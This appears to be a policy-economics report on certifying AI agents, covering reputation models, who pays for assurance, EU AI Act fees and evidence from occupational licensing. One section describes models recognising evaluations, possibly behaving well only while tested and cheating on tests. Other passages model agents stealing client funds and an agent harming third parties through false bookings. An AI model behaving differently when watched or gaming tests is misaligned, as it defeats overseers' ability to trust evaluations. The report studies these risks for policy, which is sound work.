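This argument depends heavily on the assumption that users notice every wrong answer. If they noticed one in ten, the supplier would have less reason to check, and the price needed for the same amount of checking would rise to about 2.4, slightly more than the service would be worth even to a demanding user. Competition can therefore make agents check a flight booking, but it is much less likely to make them check a legal opinion that the client can never judge, even though the model predicts the most checking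 for services of that kind.

### When a better reputation makes cheating more tempting

A supplier with a good reputation has more to lose, but it can also steal more because customers trust it with more money. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or take the money it holds and start again with a damaged reputation or a new name.

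Suppose the agent earns a 6% fee each period on the money it handles and could steal 70% of that money. It values income one period later at 90% of income today, so its current and future fees are together worth ten times one period's fee. Starting again costs 5,000, and for simplicity the agent earns nothing afterwards.

An agent that handles 10,000 could steal 7,000 but would give up fees worth 6,000. The 1,000 difference is less than the 5,000 cost of starting again, so it stays honest. If a better reputation brings it 100,000, it could steal 70,000 and would give up fees worth 60,000. The difference is now 10,000, so it steals. Stealing becomes profitable once the agent handles more than 50,000. Above that amount, a customer who chose the agent because many others trusted it with their money would be choosing one that gains by stealing.

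A better reputation doesn't always make an agent more tempted to steal. If reputations change slowly, temptation rises with reputation only when the share the agent can steal exceeds f/(1 − β), where f is the fee and β is the value today of 1 received next period. In the example, f is 0.06 and β is 0.9, so the threshold is 60%. If β were 0.95, the threshold would be 120%. The agent can't steal more than 100%, so a better reputation would always make it less tempted. When reputations change quickly, temptation can rise with reputation at some levels and fall at others.

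A stake can restore the usual effect of reputation. If the agent with 100,000 has to stake 20,000, it nets only 50,000 by stealing. If locking up the stake costs 3% per period, the agent's fee falls from 6,000 to 5,400. Honesty is still worth 54,000, so the agent has no reason to steal. In this example, a stake of a little over 14% is enough to stop temptation from rising with reputation.

A stake that is expensive to lock up can make stealing more attractive. If locking it up cost 12% per period, the fee would fall to 3,600 and honesty would be worth only 36,000. Stealing would then be 14,000 more profitable than honesty, compared with 10,000 without a stake. Gatta and colleagues assume that capital is cheaper than this, in which case a larger stake never leads an honest agent to steal, provided reputations barely change. But they also find that honest agents put no more effort into quality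 when the stake rises, and may put in less, because extra business is worth less to them. They recommend setting the stake no higher than needed to prevent cheating.

### Dropped names, empty pockets and strangers

An agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Gatta and colleagues found that forcing a cheating agent to start again generally deterred cheating better than letting it keep its old name with a lower rating, because a long track record continues to attract some business. New names are therefore a problem mainly when an agent can rebuild its reputation quickly. An agent that is free to choose will also keep or drop its old name, depending on which is more profitable.

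Supporters of reputation can reply that customers should give unknown agents only small jobs, so that rebuilding a reputation under a new name takes time. This deters cheats, but it also slows down honest newcomers. Another option, following Friedman's example of the numbered taxi, is to register the person or company behind each agent. That would be a modest legal requirement, but it would end the principle of asking for nothing in advance. Customers could also buy agents through a marketplace that can't easily change its name and would suffer if it sold bad ones.

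The threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter a supplier that is too poor to pay damages. The threat of a bad reputation still can, as long as the supplier expects to earn income in the future. A supplier that is about to close has little reason to care about its reviews. A careful customer can insist on a supplier with money or insurance, but a third party harmed by the agent has no say in which supplier the customer chooses.

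The hardest case for this position is when an agent harms people who aren't its customers. Reputation depends on customers leaving, and they may have no reason to leave if the agent served them well by harming someone else. An agent that gets its user a table by making false bookings under 20 names might have excellent reviews. The victim could sue, but would have to find out whose agent did the harm and prove that somebody was at fault. A legislature could remove the need to prove fault through strict liability, which makes suppliers pay for harm regardless of fault. Even then, the victim would have to identify the supplier and could only collect if the supplier had the money.

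## Who pays for assurance

A supplier that pays for a certificate or expects to lose lawsuits will try to recover the cost by raising its prices, so it may bear only part of that cost itself. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that reaches buyers as a higher price.

### Costs that come with every sale

Some assurance costs arise on each sale, such as the premium for insuring a single job. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set out the formula for a competitive market, which amounts to:

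pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity measures how strongly people respond to price. If the demand elasticity is 2, a 1% price rise cuts the quantity buyers want by 2%.

Suppose agents sell for 100 and a new rule adds a premium of 4 to each sale. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, the pass-through is three quarters, so buyers pay 103 and suppliers keep 99. If the elasticities are the other way round, buyers pay 101 and suppliers keep 97. Whichever side finds it harder to go elsewhere bears more of the cost. (The formula is exact only for small costs, because elasticities can change as the price moves.)

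A law that made buyers pay the premium themselves would have the same result. The listed price would fall to 99, and buyers would still spend 103 in total, including the premium. Weyl and Fabinger credit this point to Fleeming Jenkin, who made it in the early 1870s. Requiring suppliers rather than buyers to pay the premium therefore saves buyers nothing, as long as prices can adjust and buyers notice both the price and the premium.

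Agents cost almost nothing to copy, so a supplier can serve twice as many customers without its cost per customer rising. That makes supply very elastic, so in a competitive market suppliers would pass nearly all of a per-sale cost on to buyers.

Many agents have few close rivals, though, and a supplier with market power behaves differently. Suppose a single supplier sells an agent that costs 10 to supply, and 1,000 potential buyers value it at amounts spread evenly between 0 and 100. The most profitable price is 55, and 450 people buy. If a compulsory certificate then adds 15 to the cost of each sale and buyers see no value in it, the most profitable price rises to 62.50. The pass-through is half, but the losses are not split evenly. The supplier's profit falls by about 6,190 and buyers lose about 3,090. Together they lose more than the 5,625 the certifier receives, because 75 people stop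 buying an agent that was worth far more to them than it cost to supply. Weyl and Fabinger show that under monopoly generally, the supplier loses as much as the whole cost and buyers lose something on top.

A useful certificate also makes the agent worth more to buyers, so a higher price doesn't always leave them worse off. In the lemons example, buyers willingly paid at least 85 for a certified agent instead of 20 for a bad one.

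### Costs that stay the same however much a supplier sells

Most of the costs of testing an agent are fixed, and a fixed cost doesn't change a supplier's most profitable price. If the supplier above had to pay 5,000 a year for a certificate, however many agents it sold, its best price would still be 55, and its annual profit would fall by 5,000.

Buyers start to pay for certification when the fee drives suppliers out of the market. Suppose four identical suppliers compete for the same 1,000 buyers. In a standard model where each supplier decides how many copies to sell, the price is 28 and each earns 3,240 before any certification fee. If each must pay a fee of 3,000, all four stay in business and the price remains 28. At a fee of 4,000, one supplier leaves and the price rises to 32.50. The certifier collects 12,000 either way. The three remaining suppliers are better off with the higher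 fee, because each earns about 1,060 after paying it, compared with 240 at the lower fee.

A fixed fee can go years without visibly affecting prices. A supplier that decides not to enter the market affects buyers the same way as one that leaves, but is much harder to notice.

### What an assessment costs under the EU AI Act

BSI publishes a fee for conformity assessment under the EU AI Act, but not for auditing agents against AIUC-1. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) gives a day rate for most of the work, and BSI decides how many days each applicant needs. The table assumes five days for auditing the quality management system (the supplier's procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI) and the minimum of three days for reviewing the technical documentation.

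| Item | Price | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Application, for up to ten sites | €6,535 | €6,535 |
| Annual management fee, with five hours of support | €2,720 | €2,720 |
| Quality-system audit, five days | €2,390 a day | €11,950 |
| Documentation review, three days | €4,356 a day | €13,068 |
| Total | | €34,273 |

The smallest companies, called micro firms, get 20% off, which brings the total to €27,418. For a micro firm with 100 customers, that is about €274 per customer. A large company with 100,000 customers pays the full fee, which is about 34 cents per customer.

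The AI Act requires lower assessment fees for small suppliers, in proportion to their size, market and other relevant indicators, according to the European Commission's *Article 62* page. A 20% discount is hard to call proportionate when the cost per customer differs by a factor of 800. But cutting the small firm's cost to 34 cents per customer would mean charging it €34 for at least eight days of skilled work, which no commercial assessor would do without a subsidy.

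The bill could grow if the documentation review takes longer because the paperwork is incomplete or BSI has to ask for more evidence, which is more likely with a first-time applicant. A supplier that wants a predictable schedule can pay €10,925 a day for a dedicated review, which adds nearly €20,000 over three days. This makes sense only if the supplier would lose more than that by waiting. The application fee is non-refundable, even if the application fails.

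An agent that changes often could cost much more to assess. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", with an exception for systems that keep learning in ways the supplier documented at the start. If a new underlying model counted as a substantial modification, and BSI only had to do its minimum three-day review and reissue the certificate, each change would cost €14,156 before any discount. Two changes in the first year would bring the total to €62,585.

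BSI's prices also leave out the supplier's staff time and the cost of fixing problems. A company with a certificate for its AI management system may need fewer audit days, but it has already paid for that certificate.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most suppliers of AI agents will never have to pay these fees. Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, suppliers assess their own systems for all of these uses except the biometric ones, through a procedure called internal control. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, but its supplier doesn't have to hire anyone to check it. An agent that books flights isn't normally high-risk.

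A supplier of a biometric system can do its own assessment if it fully applies official European standards. If it doesn't, or if neither the standards nor their official substitutes exist, it must use a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.

The Act also covers AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The supplier follows the procedure that already applies to the product. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that if product law lets a manufacturer choose a procedure without an outside assessor, adding an AI component doesn't by itself force the manufacturer to use one.

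The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

BSI published its prices in October 2025 while, according to its price list, it was still working towards designation as a notified body. In March 2026, it announced temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation council to assess biometric systems, but it did not announce a designation (BSI, 2026). Accreditation alone is not enough, because assessors must be designated and notified to the Commission before they may assess anything under the Act, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*.

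Other assessors face delays too. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had named both authorities the Act requires, one to police the market and one to designate assessors, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Team-NB, an association of medical device assessors, warned in May that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets existing product assessors who meet certain conditions check AI components, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If few assessors are ready in time, suppliers will have to queue and may pay more than BSI's 2025 prices.

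### What licensing costs workers and their customers

The closest thing to direct evidence on who bears the cost of a compulsory standard comes from human occupations. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses differences between states in which occupations they license, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin.

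The study used a government survey of 624,723 workers between 2015 and 2018 to calculate the share of workers with a licence in each occupation in each state. It then tested whether wages and employment were unusual where that share was unusually high for both the state and the occupation. Going from no workers licensed to all workers licensed raised hourly wages by about 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and reduced employment by 29%.

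Kleiner and Soltas had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred gains and losses from employment and spending. If higher pay more than made up for the cost of getting a licence, more people would want to join the occupation, so a fall in employment suggests that workers are worse off. Customers who valued the better service more than the extra cost would spend more on it in total, so a fall in spending suggests that they are worse off too.

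On this reasoning, licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss and customers 30%. Higher wages made up for only about 60% of what workers gave up to get licensed, which was mostly time spent training. Customers' willingness to pay more for licensed workers offset about 80% of the higher price.

Neither the 12% nor the split is precise. Kleiner and Soltas had to rely on earlier research for how readily workers change occupations and how readily customers switch to something else. Across the values they considered plausible, the total loss ranged from about 8% to 22%, and the workers' share of it from 37% to 85%. The total loss was not statistically significant for some of those values, and the loss to customers was not significant for any of them. Even the fall in employment, which drives the estimate for workers,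 shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant when they compared only similar occupations within each state.

Agent suppliers would probably bear a smaller share of the loss than these workers did. An investor can move money from AI travel agents to games more readily than a barber who has trained for a year and likes cutting hair can change occupation. In the model, doubling how readily workers change occupations cuts their share of the loss from 70% to 54%. Suppliers' costs are also mostly fixed, so buyers might bear very little at first and much more once some suppliers had left.

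Two other differences limit the comparison. First, the estimates describe occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas found signs that customers value licensing much more in occupations that nearly every state licenses, and licensing probably does more good than harm in those occupations. Second, the estimates leave out harm to third parties. The overall result would reverse only if each year of required training gave society an extra benefit worth about 9% of the price of the service. Kleiner and Soltas thought this implausible for the occupations they studied, but it may be plausible for some agents.

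### Who should get the bill

Who pays the certifier matters even if prices adjust, because the payer decides whether a test happens and how many times it is repeated.

When the seller pays, one assessment covers every copy of the agent. If 100 buyers each commissioned the assessment in the table, they would spend €3.4 million in total for the same information. But when the seller pays, a supplier with few customers bears a high cost per customer, and the assessor may go easy on the company that hired it.

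A buyer has no reason to want a lenient test, and can have the agent tested on the work it will do. A bank could try out a refund agent on its own old cases and learn more than it would from a general certificate. But a buyer will pay €34,273 only if it expects the test to save it more than that. Small buyers would go without a test, or wait for somebody else to pay and then ask for the results. Buyers could share the cost if they could agree on what to test and keep the results from buyers who hadn't contributed.

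A marketplace could pay for the tests and recover the money through its commission. If testing 1,000 agents cost €34,273 each and the marketplace made 50 million sales a year, it would need about 69 cents per sale. An agent with 100 sales would contribute €69 towards its own test. This helps small suppliers a lot, but it turns a fixed cost into a per-sale cost, which immediately raises prices for buyers. A supplier with a million sales would contribute €685,000, which gives it a reason to sell somewhere else. A marketplace that sells its own agents also has an interest in how its rivals do on the test.

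The case for public funding is strongest when a test protects people other than the buyer and seller. Taxpayers who never use an agent might still receive the protection they pay for. They would have less reason to fund tests of whether an agent finds cheap hotels.

If tests are free, suppliers of bad agents can keep trying until they pass, whoever funds the tests. In the earlier example, these suppliers stayed away from a hard enough test because each attempt cost 15 per sale. A marketplace or a government that funds tests would have to limit the number of attempts or charge for repeats.

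A supplier can pay for an assessment without choosing the assessor. The AI Act usually lets the supplier pick any notified body, but the Omnibus makes an exception for certain systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, such as those whose supplier also built the underlying general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the supplier applies to the European Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body, but the supplier still pays that body directly. When a system meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities needs assessment by a notified body, a public authority does the assessment.

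### The price data that would settle it

There seems to be no published estimate of pass-through for AI agents. Stolper's *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes* shows what one would involve. It estimates how much of a fuel tax reached retail prices and how this varied with local competition and consumer characteristics. Pass-through is easy to estimate for fuel because petrol stations display their prices and a litre of petrol is the same from one month to the next.

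A study of AI agents would need the prices customers actually paid, since large companies negotiate discounts. It would also need data on how much each supplier spent on assurance, when it spent the money and how many customers it had. Some suppliers charge by the month and others by the task. A supplier that kept its monthly price the same might still recover its assurance costs by allowing fewer tasks.

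The start of the EU rules in December 2027 may provide a good test of how much of the cost suppliers pass on to customers, if they sell the same hiring or credit-scoring agents inside and outside Europe. Suppose the rules cost a supplier €10 a month per European customer, and its European price then rises from €50 to €54 while its price elsewhere falls from €50 to €48. The European price has risen by €6 relative to the price elsewhere, so the supplier has passed on 60% of the cost. Looking at Europe alone would suggest 40%, because it would miss the general fall in prices. The comparison would fail if the supplier spread the cost of the European rules over all its customers.

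Such a study would also have to count the suppliers that stopped selling in Europe. A price comparison would miss them because they would have no European price, yet a fixed cost affects buyers mainly by causing suppliers to leave.

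## Whether compulsory standards raise quality or only prices

A higher price can be worth paying if buyers get a better agent. Leland's model shows how a minimum standard could achieve this, but it assumes that the law removes the worst sellers. Economists have been able to test that assumption in human occupations because US states have licensed the same work at different times and with varying strictness. The results are mixed.

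### Home repairs

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a US website where customers ask plumbers, painters and other tradespeople for quotes. Customers see each tradesperson's price and reviews, and a badge if the website has verified their licence.

The website usually took several days to verify a licence, so the researchers could compare the same person's success just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference to the chance of being hired, although the data can't rule out a change of about one percentage point, which would matter because only 7% of quotes led to a recorded hire. A first review raised the chance by 2.8 points. In a separate survey of 5,219 people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% listed licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

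Customers might ignore licences because they trust the law to keep bad tradespeople out. Farronato and colleagues therefore scored how strict the rules were for 18 occupations across 44 states. Where the rules were one standard deviation stricter, customers got 2.2% fewer quotes and paid 3.2% more, but they were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between pest control in Oregon, which requires two exams and $206 in fees, and plumbing in Rhode Island, which requires two exams, $737 in fees and five years of experience.

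Most of the price increase fell on big jobs. Prices rose by about 3% for jobs that the researchers predicted would cost less than $1,000, and by roughly a quarter for more expensive ones. (The paper gives 21.4% for the expensive jobs, but that is the increase on top of the one for cheaper jobs.)

The satisfaction estimate is precise enough to rule out a rise in five-star reviews of more than about one percentage point. But a customer who gives a roofer five stars may not discover a missed safety step for years. The average job cost $239, so the 3.2% price increase comes to less than $8. If stricter rules prevented one hidden $10,000 defect in every 1,300 jobs, the savings would cover the higher prices, and the reviews would barely change.

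The strictness score also depends heavily on fees, exams and minimum ages, and hardly at all on education. The study is therefore good evidence that higher fees and more exams for plumbers don't make their customers more satisfied, but weak evidence about training. It also left out states that had no statewide rules for an occupation, so it compares strict rules only with lax ones.

The published version of the study, by Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), adds some evidence that customers treat licences and reviews as substitutes. If so, a licence would be worth more to customers who had no reviews to consult.

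### Midwives

Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied midwifery, a much more dangerous service. In the early 1900s, most American women gave birth at home with a doctor or a midwife, and about 650 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Most states let anybody work as a midwife. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began to require midwives to have a licence.

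States began licensing midwives in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in maternal deaths after each law with the change in other states over the same years. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8%, or about 44 per 100,000 births. Midwives attended around 40% of births before the First World War. If that share stayed the same and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

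Better general hygiene probably doesn't explain the pattern, because it should have reduced other infections too, and deaths from tetanus and from sepsis unrelated to childbirth barely changed. Maternal deaths also weren't falling unusually fast in these states before they passed the laws. The effect was larger in towns, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

Doctors led the campaign for midwife licensing laws, and they competed with midwives for patients. Studies at the time found that mothers died more often with a doctor than with a trained midwife. Friedman was suspicious of licensing because of this kind of self-interest, but in this case licensing still saved lives.

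Deaths fell by about 5% even in states with light requirements. In these states, eight of the 18 with data from before and after the law, midwives could get a licence after basic instruction from a nurse or health officer. Deaths may have fallen further in states that required midwives to graduate from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance. The laws combined training with a ban on untrained midwives, so nobody can tell how many of these lives would have been saved by free, voluntary training alone.

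The early licensing laws took untrained midwives away, but licensing in recent decades has given patients more choice. Kiser used birth records from 1989 to 2021 to study states that began to license midwives who weren't nurses. Home births rose by 20 to 30%, with little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

### Teachers

A standard can remove the worst suppliers without changing average quality much. *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution* (Larsen, Ju and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect among American teachers. In the paper's model, stricter rules keep out weak candidates but can also put off strong ones, who have better-paid alternatives.

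The study covered 37 kinds of teacher licensing requirement from 1991 to 2007, when some states tightened their rules and others loosened them. Michigan and Arizona did both, according to *Teacher licensing laws keep out least qualified teachers*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. The study measured a teacher's quality by the average admission-test score of new students at the college the teacher had attended.

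When the rules for teachers became stricter by one standard deviation, quality near the bottom of the range (the 10th percentile) rose by 0.14 standard deviations among secondary school teachers. Their average quality and quality at the top of the range showed no clear change, nor did quality among primary school teachers. The gain came from requirements to take academic courses. Teacher tests, courses in teaching methods and background checks had no reliable effect.

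Academic requirements unsurprisingly keep out people from less academic colleges, but that doesn't show whether pupils learned more as a result. Larsen and colleagues note that research on the link between teachers' academic ability and pupils' test scores is mixed. A standard for AI agents could have the same problem if the regulator judged its success by benchmark scores.

### Why the results differ

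Most earlier studies found the same as the one on home repairs. Farronato and colleagues list research on electricians, dentists, accountants and other occupations in which stricter rules mostly failed to improve quality or made it worse. Anderson and colleagues describe a study of US Air Force recruits, whose teeth were no healthier if they had grown up in states with the strictest rules for dentists. (Research on child care, however, found higher quality alongside fewer centres.)

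The midwifery laws probably worked better partly because there were no rules before them. The first rule in an unregulated market can remove people who don't know to wash their hands. By the time a state is deciding whether a plumber needs four years of experience or five, the worst plumbers have probably already left the trade.

Patients also had no good way to find a safe midwife for themselves. A midwife who attended 50 births a year would have lost a mother about once every three years. Reducing the risk by 18% would have made that about once every four years, a difference no family could have noticed from her reputation. People hiring a painter, by contrast, can read dozens of reviews from customers who have seen the finished work.

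The content of the requirements also mattered. Midwives learned to keep their hands and equipment clean, to leave a normal birth alone and to call a doctor when something went wrong. This training was directly related to how they did their work, whereas a higher licence fee is not related to how a plumber works. Deaths from puerperal fever, an infection that caused 38% of maternal deaths in the period, fell by about 8%.

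A compulsory standard for AI agents therefore seems most likely to raise quality if the worst agents do serious harm, customers can't foresee it, and the test checks for a known cause of that harm. Requiring a payment agent to use only approved accounts is a bit like making midwives wash their hands, while requiring a high score on a general benchmark is more like requiring teachers to take more academic courses. Customer ratings probably make any compulsory test a waste of money for an agent that recommends restaurants.

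### Testing software instead of people

A regulator can afford enough trial runs of an agent to look for quite rare failures. It needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 jobs. If each run costs $1, the whole test costs $3,000, which is 0.3 cents per job if copies of the agent then do a million jobs. But if the regulator wrongly passes an agent with a million users, all of them have a bad agent.

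Test results for an agent can also go out of date quickly. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent that its developers benchmarked 574 times in 52 days, or about 11 times a day. Not every run followed a change to the agent, but a company that tests this often is probably changing its product often too. At that rate, it would run about 1,000 tests between quarterly inspections.

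The study compares several ways of shortening the benchmark, such as reusing results that stayed the same in earlier runs. A reliable short test might be cheap enough to require after every update. But reusing an old result assumes that the update didn't affect it, and a regulator would mainly want to catch unexpected side effects.

People drive more carefully during a driving test, and an AI agent might also behave more carefully if it can recognise a test. Current models often can. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether each came from an evaluation. The models would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three big developers did better than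 its predecessors.

The models were answering a direct question, so the result doesn't show that they would notice a test unprompted or behave differently if they did. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it might be in a test.

Agents that can recognise a test are a bigger problem for standards of safe behaviour than for standards of ability. An agent that can't book a flight won't gain the ability by recognising that it is being tested, although Li and colleagues cite models that cheated on tests of ability by exploiting the fact that they were tests. An agent that would misuse a customer's password could behave well until the test was over. An agent that is safe in use could also fail by misbehaving in a simulation because nothing there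 has real consequences.

Developers can check how realistic their tests are by comparing them with ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for how often the model mentioned that it was in a test. The rate was about the same in safety tests as in real use, except in tests that tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute makes a similar comparison using records of its staff's work with an AI coding tool. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that models may always be able to recognise some tests, because those tests involve high-stakes jobs that people probably don't yet give to AI.

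### How well agent tests predict performance

Even an agent that behaves the same way when tested may do worse with real customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied a popular benchmark for customer-service agents in which an AI model normally plays the customer. They recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, keeping the agent and the 165 tasks the same.

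The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played the customer made the agent look better than it did with people. They tended to be polite, give all the details at once and put up with the agent's mistakes. A regulator with a pass mark of 70% could therefore have approved an agent that would have failed with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which tested a different agent, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

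The benchmark's automatic score poorly predicted what people thought of the result. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Some of these people may have been wrong, since they judged the conversation while the benchmark checked the final state of the database. They were also paid volunteers playing a role, and may have been more patient than someone who had really missed a flight.

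Tests can also make an agent look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites research on cybersecurity tests in which agents kept improving as they processed more text, up to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). An agent that fails to break into a computer in a test with a lower limit might succeed if allowed to process more text.

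Some researchers are trying to make tests more like real work. *AlphaEval* (2026) built 94 tasks from the needs of companies that use agents in their business, and the best agent averaged 64.41. Realistic tasks should predict performance better, but someone has to check this against results for customers. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging a benchmark by how well its ranking of agents matches their ranking on new tasks, and acknowledges that parts of the proposal are still untested.

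In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. Much of the best evidence on how agents perform is therefore probably inside companies, where regulators can't see it.

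### A trial that would settle it

A regulator or a large marketplace could begin by testing every agent and keeping the scores secret. All the agents would stay on sale for six months while independent checkers counted their failures. If agents with low scores failed no more often than the others, there would be no point in making the test compulsory. This would be a sensible way to study AI agents that book travel, but not agents that might cause a disaster.

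If the test did predict failures, the next step would be to find out what a compulsory standard adds. A marketplace with 60 categories of work could divide them at random into three groups of 20. It would use no test in the first group, publish every agent's score but let all of them sell in the second, and admit only agents that passed in the third. Comparing the second group with the third would separate the effect of the ban from the effect of better information, which the midwifery study couldn't do.

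The marketplace would have to randomise whole categories instead of individual agents. If only half the travel agents had to pass, customers could switch to the other half, and the trial would show little about prices or entry. The marketplace would need to record the number of jobs and suppliers as well as prices and failures, because a standard could appear to improve quality just by driving customers away. It would also need reports of harm from people outside the marketplace.

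If 1% of jobs fail and the standard reduces this to 0.8%, a trial needs about 36,000 jobs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If failures are 100 times rarer, detecting the same proportional reduction takes about 3.6 million jobs in each group. These figures assume that jobs fail independently, but copies of the same agent tend to fail together. A trial of 36,000 jobs done by five agents would mostly measure those five, so the trial would need many different agents.

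Legislators could get similar evidence by phasing in a requirement, with a lottery to decide which kinds of agent have to comply first. They would need to start counting failures well before the first deadline. The national death statistics that Anderson and colleagues used covered only ten states in 1900 and didn't cover all 48 until 1933. As a result, four of the 22 states that licensed midwives during the period have no usable before-and-after record.

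## What assurance costs do to new and small suppliers

The cost of a certificate may keep a new supplier out of the market, because the supplier has few customers to spread that cost over. But a new supplier also has no reputation to offer buyers instead, so a certificate may be its only way to enter.

Suppose buyers think a well-known company's agents are good 95% of the time and an unknown company's half the time. With the earlier values of 100 for a good agent and 20 for a bad one, they will pay 96 for the known brand and 60 for the newcomer. A good agent costs 70 to supply, so the newcomer can't sell one at a profit. An accurate certificate raises what buyers will pay the newcomer to 100, a margin of 30 per sale. If the certificate costs 34,000 a year, the newcomer must make 1,134 sales a year to cover it. If the brand cuts its price to 80, buyers expect to gain 16 by choosing the brand,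 so they will pay the newcomer at most 84, and it must make 2,429 sales.

The brand could charge only 4 more with a certificate, so voluntary certificates should appeal most to unknown suppliers, if they can find customers fast enough.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, required app developers to get users' consent before processing their data, to keep the data secure and to delete it on request. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps used to disappear each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the store had about a third fewer apps than a year earlier, and quarterly launches of new apps had fallen by 47%.

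The researchers often didn't spot a new app until months after its release, and this delay alone would have made recent launches look scarce. They therefore compared each quarter's apps with earlier apps at the same age.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of use, so few people can have missed them. The greater loss was the apps that were never launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall. This suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed, so the law also deterred many that would have. Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

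The study has no control group. Apps from six countries outside the EU disappeared at about the same rate as European ones, so either the law affected developers everywhere or something else caused the decline. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google was clearing out old apps. The decline began eight weeks before the law took effect, with the loss of 116,654 apps in a single day. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps.

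This is a serious objection to the figure for disappearing apps, but a weaker one to the fall in launches, because launches in Apple's store also fell by about half, which Google's clear-out can't explain. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven had decided not to release an app they had already built. That is a much smaller effect than 47%, although the survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

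GDPR is an imperfect guide to assurance for agents. It raised developers' costs, but it also reduced what they could earn from personal data, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. It gave developers no certificate to show customers, so the study measures the burden of a rule without the benefit a certificate might bring. The study also counted apps rather than companies, so it can't show whether small developers suffered more than large ones.

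### Being first in the queue

Approval takes time as well as money, and the wait can depend on whether a company is the first to apply. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School found that the first company to seek US approval for a new kind of medical device waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer than those that followed. Stern estimated that the delay cost at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs, by contrast, had found that pioneers had an advantage.

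Small firms were less likely to go first. *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business summary of a conference version of the work, reports that the share of firms short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers.

Neither the company nor the regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), knew what evidence an application should contain. This contributed more to the delay than the novelty of the technology, which explained little of it. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%. The first supplier of an agent that negotiates leases could face the same problem. It would spend months helping the examiner work out what to test, and its competitors would get the answer without doing that work.

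Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established medical devices. Some, such as soft contact lenses, moved from a process that cost an average of $75 million to one that cost $24 million. Compared with devices whose rules stayed the same, entry by firms that had never had a device approved rose tenfold, and entry by firms with other approved devices rose fourfold. Increases this large probably started from small numbers. When the FDA began requiring little more than registration for lower-risk devices, entry by inexperienced firms tripled, while entry by experienced ones didn't change. Serious injuries and deaths did not rise significantly in either case.

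Part of the explanation may be that FDA approval had protected manufacturers from lawsuits. Firms that lost this protection had a new reason to be careful, and safety improved most at large firms, which had more to lose in court.

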